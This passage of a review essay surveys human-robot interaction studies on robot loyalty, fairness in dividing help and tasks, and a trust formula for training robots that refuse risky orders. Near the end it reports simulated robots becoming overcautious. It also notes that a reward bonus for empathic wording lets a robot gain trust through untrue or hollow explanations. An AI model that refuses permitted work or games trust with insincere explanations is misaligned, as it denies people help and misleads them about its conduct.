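Ownership may decide which group people think a robot belongs to before the robot does anything. *A Robot Among People* (2026) describes experiments in which a small robot on a whiteboard followed a group discussion with its gaze, nodded and shook its head. The researchers told participants that it belonged to an outside body, to one member, to the participant or to the whole group. The robot behaved identically each time, but depending on its stated owner, people could see it as an ally, an outsider, common property, a spokesman for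 everyone or a quiet troublemaker. Designers who give agents in-group weights treat loyalty as part of the agent's objective, but people may see a nod from a rival's robot as disloyal whatever its objective is.

Being seen as loyal doesn't seem to give a robot much influence, either. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025), participants matched keywords to images alongside two robots, one of which was designed to show awareness of values. They rated that robot higher on loyalty and purity, but when it alone disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 2.8% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the other robot. They switched much more often, 22.7% of the time, when both robots disagreed with them.

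*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports that people judge other AIs for the immoral act of one. Montrey and Shultz's simulated agents made the same mistake when they kept a single estimate for the whole other group. If people group machines together in this way, a manufacturer of decent robots will still lose trust when a competitor's robot betrays someone.

None of this settles whether robots should be partial, because people may well approve of a robot that favours them at somebody else's expense.

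### Robots that divide help and work

Experiments on fairness have the advantage that participants can be treated unfairly themselves. Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, had 40 people play the video game Space Invaders against a robot, while a second robot helped both players by shooting enemies on either side of the screen. In the first round it helped them equally. In each of the next two it favoured one player for half of the game, either early or late. Some participants were always the favoured player, and for the others it was always the rival robot. Afterwards, participants watched a recording and marked how fair the helper had seemed at each moment.

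Participants' judgments of fairness changed during the game and depended on when the robot helped one person more than another. A robot could therefore give everyone the same amount of help by the end and still seem unfair along the way. Timing also matters for the inequity-averse agents built by Hughes and colleagues, because older rewards count for less in the totals they use.

Claure and colleagues also tested a theory from workplace research that traces a sense of unfairness to three things: someone is worse off, whoever caused it could have acted differently, and the act broke a moral norm. The first and third together predicted people's judgments better than all three. This fits the laboratory results for Ray, where responsibility mattered less for the robot than for the woman. However, the helper divided its efforts between a person and a machine, and people may react differently when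 the rival is a human colleague.

Workplace robots will more often divide tasks between people. In a user study for *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025), a simulated robot assigned tasks to each participant and a teammate, who was really a program. Participants rated separately whether the robot had given both teammates the tasks they were best at and whether it had given them the tasks they preferred. Neither is the same as equality or proportionality. Two people can have equal workloads while one gets all the tasks they both hate, and an agent that compares only total workloads would not detect this.

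People also want different kinds of fairness in different settings. In the studies that Bonnefon and colleagues review, people preferred university admission programs to accept similar proportions of each demographic group, which resembles equality. For loans, they preferred to prioritize the applicants most likely to repay, which is closer to proportionality. For bail, they wanted the same rate of false alarms for every group. A robot with a single fairness weight, of the kind Sagar used, cannot follow these preferences unless its labels change with the setting.

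### From ratings to rewards

Researchers have begun to use such ratings to train robots. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) built a simulation in which a human partner gives a robot orders of uncertain risk. They first asked people to rate how a robot responded in situations such as a supervisor telling it to carry an overloaded crate. The robot could comply, refuse and express concern, or refuse and offer to fetch a trolley instead. People trusted the robot most when it offered an alternative and found it most empathic when it expressed concern. As in the nursing studies, people accepted disobedience, but their judgments also depended on how the robot worded its refusal.

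Kuzmenko and Shvai then turned the ratings into a formula for the simulated partner's trust:

new trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + gain if the outcome is safe − loss if there is an accident + gain if the robot explains a refusal

Here λ is the rate at which trust fades. If trust is 0.6 and λ is 0.1, a safe, explained refusal raises trust to 0.62, with the safe outcome adding 0.05 and the explanation adding 0.03. An accident subtracts 0.3, which lowers trust to 0.24 from the same starting point. The robot's reward combines task progress with penalties for accidents, blame and trust that is too low or too high.

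In the simulation, forbidding the robot to comply with high-risk orders eliminated unsafe obedience, and explaining refusals helped maintain trust. Robots that learned under an adjustable penalty for accidents tended to become overcautious. The safety result is a reason to use a constraint here instead of a weight. The trust result is less informative because the formula raises trust by the same amount for every explanation, even if it is untrue or the tenth in an hour. The reward also includes a bonus for empathic or constructive wording, so a robot can gain by sounding concerned. Kuipers's proposal to have cars signal that they are careful carries the same risk.

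The formula depends on the quality of the ratings, and people who live with a robot may not react as raters do. Jongen suspected that participants were judging Job as a character in a story, and some judgments of Ray changed when a live robot replaced the video. The stories may also be about the wrong things. In another survey, respondents described wrongs they had personally seen an AI commit, and 31% described an AI exposing personal information, which rarely comes up in stories about nurses, soldiers and runaway trolleys. A hospital that wanted to train a nursing robot on human judgments would do better to collect them from its own patients and staff after several months with the robot, including patients who had refused their medicine.
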